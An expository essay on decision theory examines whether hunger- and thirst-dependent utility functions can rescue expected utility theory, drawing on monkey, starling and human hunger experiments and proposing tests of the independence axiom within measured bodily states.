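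The two monkeys, Tigger and Aragorn, had both taken part in the earlier experiment, so this is not an independent replication. The evidence that monkeys violate the independence axiom comes from one laboratory and three animals.

In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (2021), Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues at the same laboratory found that monkeys' choices satisfy another axiom, continuity, which prospect theory shares with expected utility theory. So for these animals, the doubt about expected utility theory concerns independence, and it arises without any change in hunger or thirst. If a monkey violates independence while its state is constant, that is evidence against the theory as a description of its choices, but a shift in risk-taking between states cannot be.

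### Predicting gambles from a fitted curve

Expected utility can still predict many choices well. In *Utility functions predict variance and skewness risk preferences in monkeys*, Genest, Stauffer and Schultz (2016) plotted utility curves for rewards between 0.1 and 1.3 ml from two macaques' choices involving gambles with two equally likely prizes. The curves were convex up to about 1 ml and concave above that. The researchers then used the curves to predict choices between gambles with three prizes.

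The certainty equivalents the curves predicted did not differ significantly from those the monkeys revealed. Some of the new gambles had the same average but different spreads. Monkey B preferred the wider spread when the average was low, where the curve is convex, and the narrower one when the average was high (p = 0.016). A rule such as "choose the option with the largest possible prize" would not have predicted its preference at the high average.

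Other gambles had the same average and variance but differed in skewness. For example, an equal chance of 0.32, 0.42 or 1.06 ml and an equal chance of 0.14, 0.78 or 0.88 ml both average 0.6 ml and have the same variance, so the formula that Symmonds and colleagues fitted to their fasting men would give them equal value. A logarithmic curve gives the gamble with the occasional large prize a slightly higher value, 0.556 against 0.551. The monkeys' own curves also gave higher values to gambles of this kind, and the monkeys preferred them.

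This success is compatible with the failures of independence. Every prize within one of these gambles was equally likely, a design Genest and colleagues chose to avoid differences in how the monkeys distorted probabilities. A curve fitted to such choices can incorporate a constant distortion and still predict well, but it may fail when the probabilities vary. When Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues used their fitted models to predict new indifference points over varying probabilities, prospect theory predicted them more accurately than expected utility for two monkeys and no better for the third.

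The curves also predict choices less well outside gambling. Bujold and colleagues compared each monkey's curve from gambles with one from choices between two certain drinks. They estimated the second curve from how reliably the monkey picked the larger of two amounts that differed by 0.02 to 0.06 ml, assuming that a more reliable choice means a bigger difference in utility. The two curves differed, and allowing for distorted probabilities brought them closer together but did not make them match. This mismatch doesn't violate the axioms, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe choices between lotteries, not how reliably someone picks the better of two certain things.

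### Can a hunger-dependent utility function fit anything?

A critic may raise Becker's worry here and object that a defender can blame any conflict between choices on a change of bodily state. A defender can also redescribe the outcomes. Someone who takes a mango from a bowl with many mangoes and one apple, but an apple when there are equal numbers of both, seems inconsistent. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that taking the last apple is impolite, so "an apple" and "the last apple" are different outcomes. If a defender can redescribe choices like this whenever they seem inconsistent, no choice can violate the axioms.

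In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the classic discussion of this problem, the philosopher John Broome argues that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Water when thirsty and water when sated therefore count as different outcomes, but £30 won while hungry and £30 won after breakfast count as the same if the winner will spend the money next week either way. The rule blocks the easiest excuses for inconsistent choices, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, which the axioms do not supply. Someone who wants to use the axioms to describe behaviour rather than judge it may prefer to replace that judgement with a measurement.

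Even without such a rule, a separate utility function for each state cannot fit every pattern of choices. Suppose a hungry person chooses between a certain 10 shekels and each of 25 lotteries, which combine five prizes with five probabilities. About 33.5 million patterns of answers are possible. If more money is always better, anyone who accepts a lottery must also accept it with a bigger prize or a higher chance of winning, which leaves at most 252 patterns. The same limit applies when the person is fed. Prospect theory allows the same 252 patterns, so these lotteries can show that a person is choosing carelessly or randomly, but not whether expected utility is the right account.

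A better reply is to name tests that a hunger-dependent utility function could fail:

- Fix a bodily state by a measurement made in advance, and test whether choices in that state obey the axioms, above all independence.
- Fit a utility function to some choices in that state, and use it to predict choices between new gambles in the same state.
- Write one function that takes the state as an input, and use it to predict choices in a state that played no part in the fitting.

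### Testing the axioms in a measured state

Researchers have tested the axioms only piecemeal. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested independence thoroughly but did not measure thirst. Yamada tested marmosets at three levels of hunger, but for transitivity rather than independence. Ashton and colleagues tested independence in hungry and fed people but left the results out of their presentation.

The closest experiment in people is *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger* (Shabat-Simon, Shuster and colleagues, 2018). Forty-six students in Tel Aviv fasted for 12 hours before each of two sessions and received breakfast at one of them. In 50 trials, they divided tokens between two accounts whose prices varied from trial to trial. Each account was equally likely to be the one that paid.

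Suppose a person divides money between two accounts, and a coin toss decides which one she is paid. On one trial she can have £12 on heads, £6 on tails or a mixture, and she picks £2 on heads and £5 on tails. On another trial she can have £6 on heads, £12 on tails or a mixture, and she picks £5 on heads and £2 on tails. Each time she could have afforded the other combination with money to spare, so her choices conflict. Economists call the rule against such conflicts the generalised axiom of revealed preference. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* explains that, by a theorem of Afriat, choices that satisfy this axiom fit some well-behaved utility function.

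The students were close to consistent in both sessions. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency, they averaged 0.05 when hungry and 0.07 after breakfast, and Shabat-Simon and colleagues found no significant effect of hunger. They note that hunger has little room to improve choices that are already this consistent. Passing this test doesn't show that a person maximizes expected utility. The utility function in Afriat's theorem covers whole combinations of payoffs and need not be linear in the probabilities, so a person who gives a 50% chance too much or too little weight can still pass the test.

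None of these studies gave the same people or animals the paired choices of an independence test at two measured levels of hunger or thirst. If violations of independence were equally common at both levels, hunger or thirst would not be their cause, and expected utility would fail at both. If violations appeared only when choices from the two levels were pooled, state-dependent utility would have passed a demanding test.

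### Predicting within a state and between states

Research has gone further in testing prediction, but again without measuring the animal's state. Genest and colleagues limited satiety by keeping sessions short and pooled the choices, so their curves describe a monkey at its average thirst. A stronger design would fit one curve to choices made when thirsty and another to choices made when sated, then test whether each curve predicts choices between new gambles in its own state better than the other does. If the thirsty curve predicted sated choices just as well, the second curve would be unnecessary.

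If utility depends on total holdings, a monkey's choices in one state of thirst constrain its choices in another. To test this, a researcher could give a thirsty monkey that holds 100 ml of water another 150 ml, wait for the water to reach its blood, and offer it an even chance of nothing or 150 ml. On another day, the researcher would skip the first drink and offer an even chance of 150 or 300 ml. The monkey ends with 250 or 400 ml in both cases, so any fixed function of total water requires the certainty equivalent to be exactly 150 ml higher on the second day. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalents are 66 ml and 216 ml. The researcher has no parameter to adjust, so the test could rule out the whole family of functions. It is hard to run, however, because 300 ml is about what a monkey drinks in a session, which allows only one gamble a day.

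Researchers have compared some functions of this kind with choices across states, and the simplest ones did badly. Fixed functions of body water did not fit the monkeys' choices between sips, and the gradual budget rule did not fit the choices of Caraco's juncos. Minamimoto and colleagues did link states successfully with a multiplier fitted to blood concentration, but for how hard monkeys worked, not which gambles they chose. These failures are evidence against the charge that such functions can fit anything. A defender can still fit the choices by letting thirst and drink size enter the function separately, but can then no longer predict the direction of the next shift.

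Schuck-Paim and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own field. Their hungrier starlings preferred the larger, later meal, while other experiments have found that hungrier animals become more impulsive. The expected direction of the shift depends on details such as the pause between meals and the curvature of the value of reserves. A biologist has to settle these details beforehand, as with the energy budget rule.

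### Which measure of hunger?

The tests also require agreement on what the bodily state is, and the Tel Aviv experiment shows that this can matter a lot. Shabat-Simon and colleagues measured hunger with ratings and with alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva whose level rises after a meal. The two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations from −0.16 to 0.17 across the four times when the students gave both.

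The students also chose between 10 shekels for certain and lotteries. They took the lottery in 32% of choices about money when hungry and 31% after breakfast, and their ratings of hunger did not predict their choices. Only the enzyme measure showed an effect of hunger. The researchers regard students with a smaller rise in the enzyme as hungrier, and in the hungry session these students responded more strongly to lotteries with a higher average payoff.

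Shabat-Simon and colleagues conclude that the enzyme is the better measure, partly because the students' enzyme levels were very similar on the two mornings before breakfast, while their ratings already differed. This supports the enzyme's reliability but doesn't show that it measures hunger. The enzyme also rises over the morning in people who have not eaten. A researcher who chose between the measures after seeing the lottery choices would regain much of the freedom that the critic objects to.

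Fixing the measure in advance removes that freedom, but if the choices then violate the axioms, a defender of the theory can still say that the measure missed the part of hunger that matters, such as the taste of a recent drink or the state in which the animal learned the options. An experimenter can then control for that factor too, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues did with food intake. This defense becomes less plausible each time a violation persists under another control, but no single experiment can rule it out.
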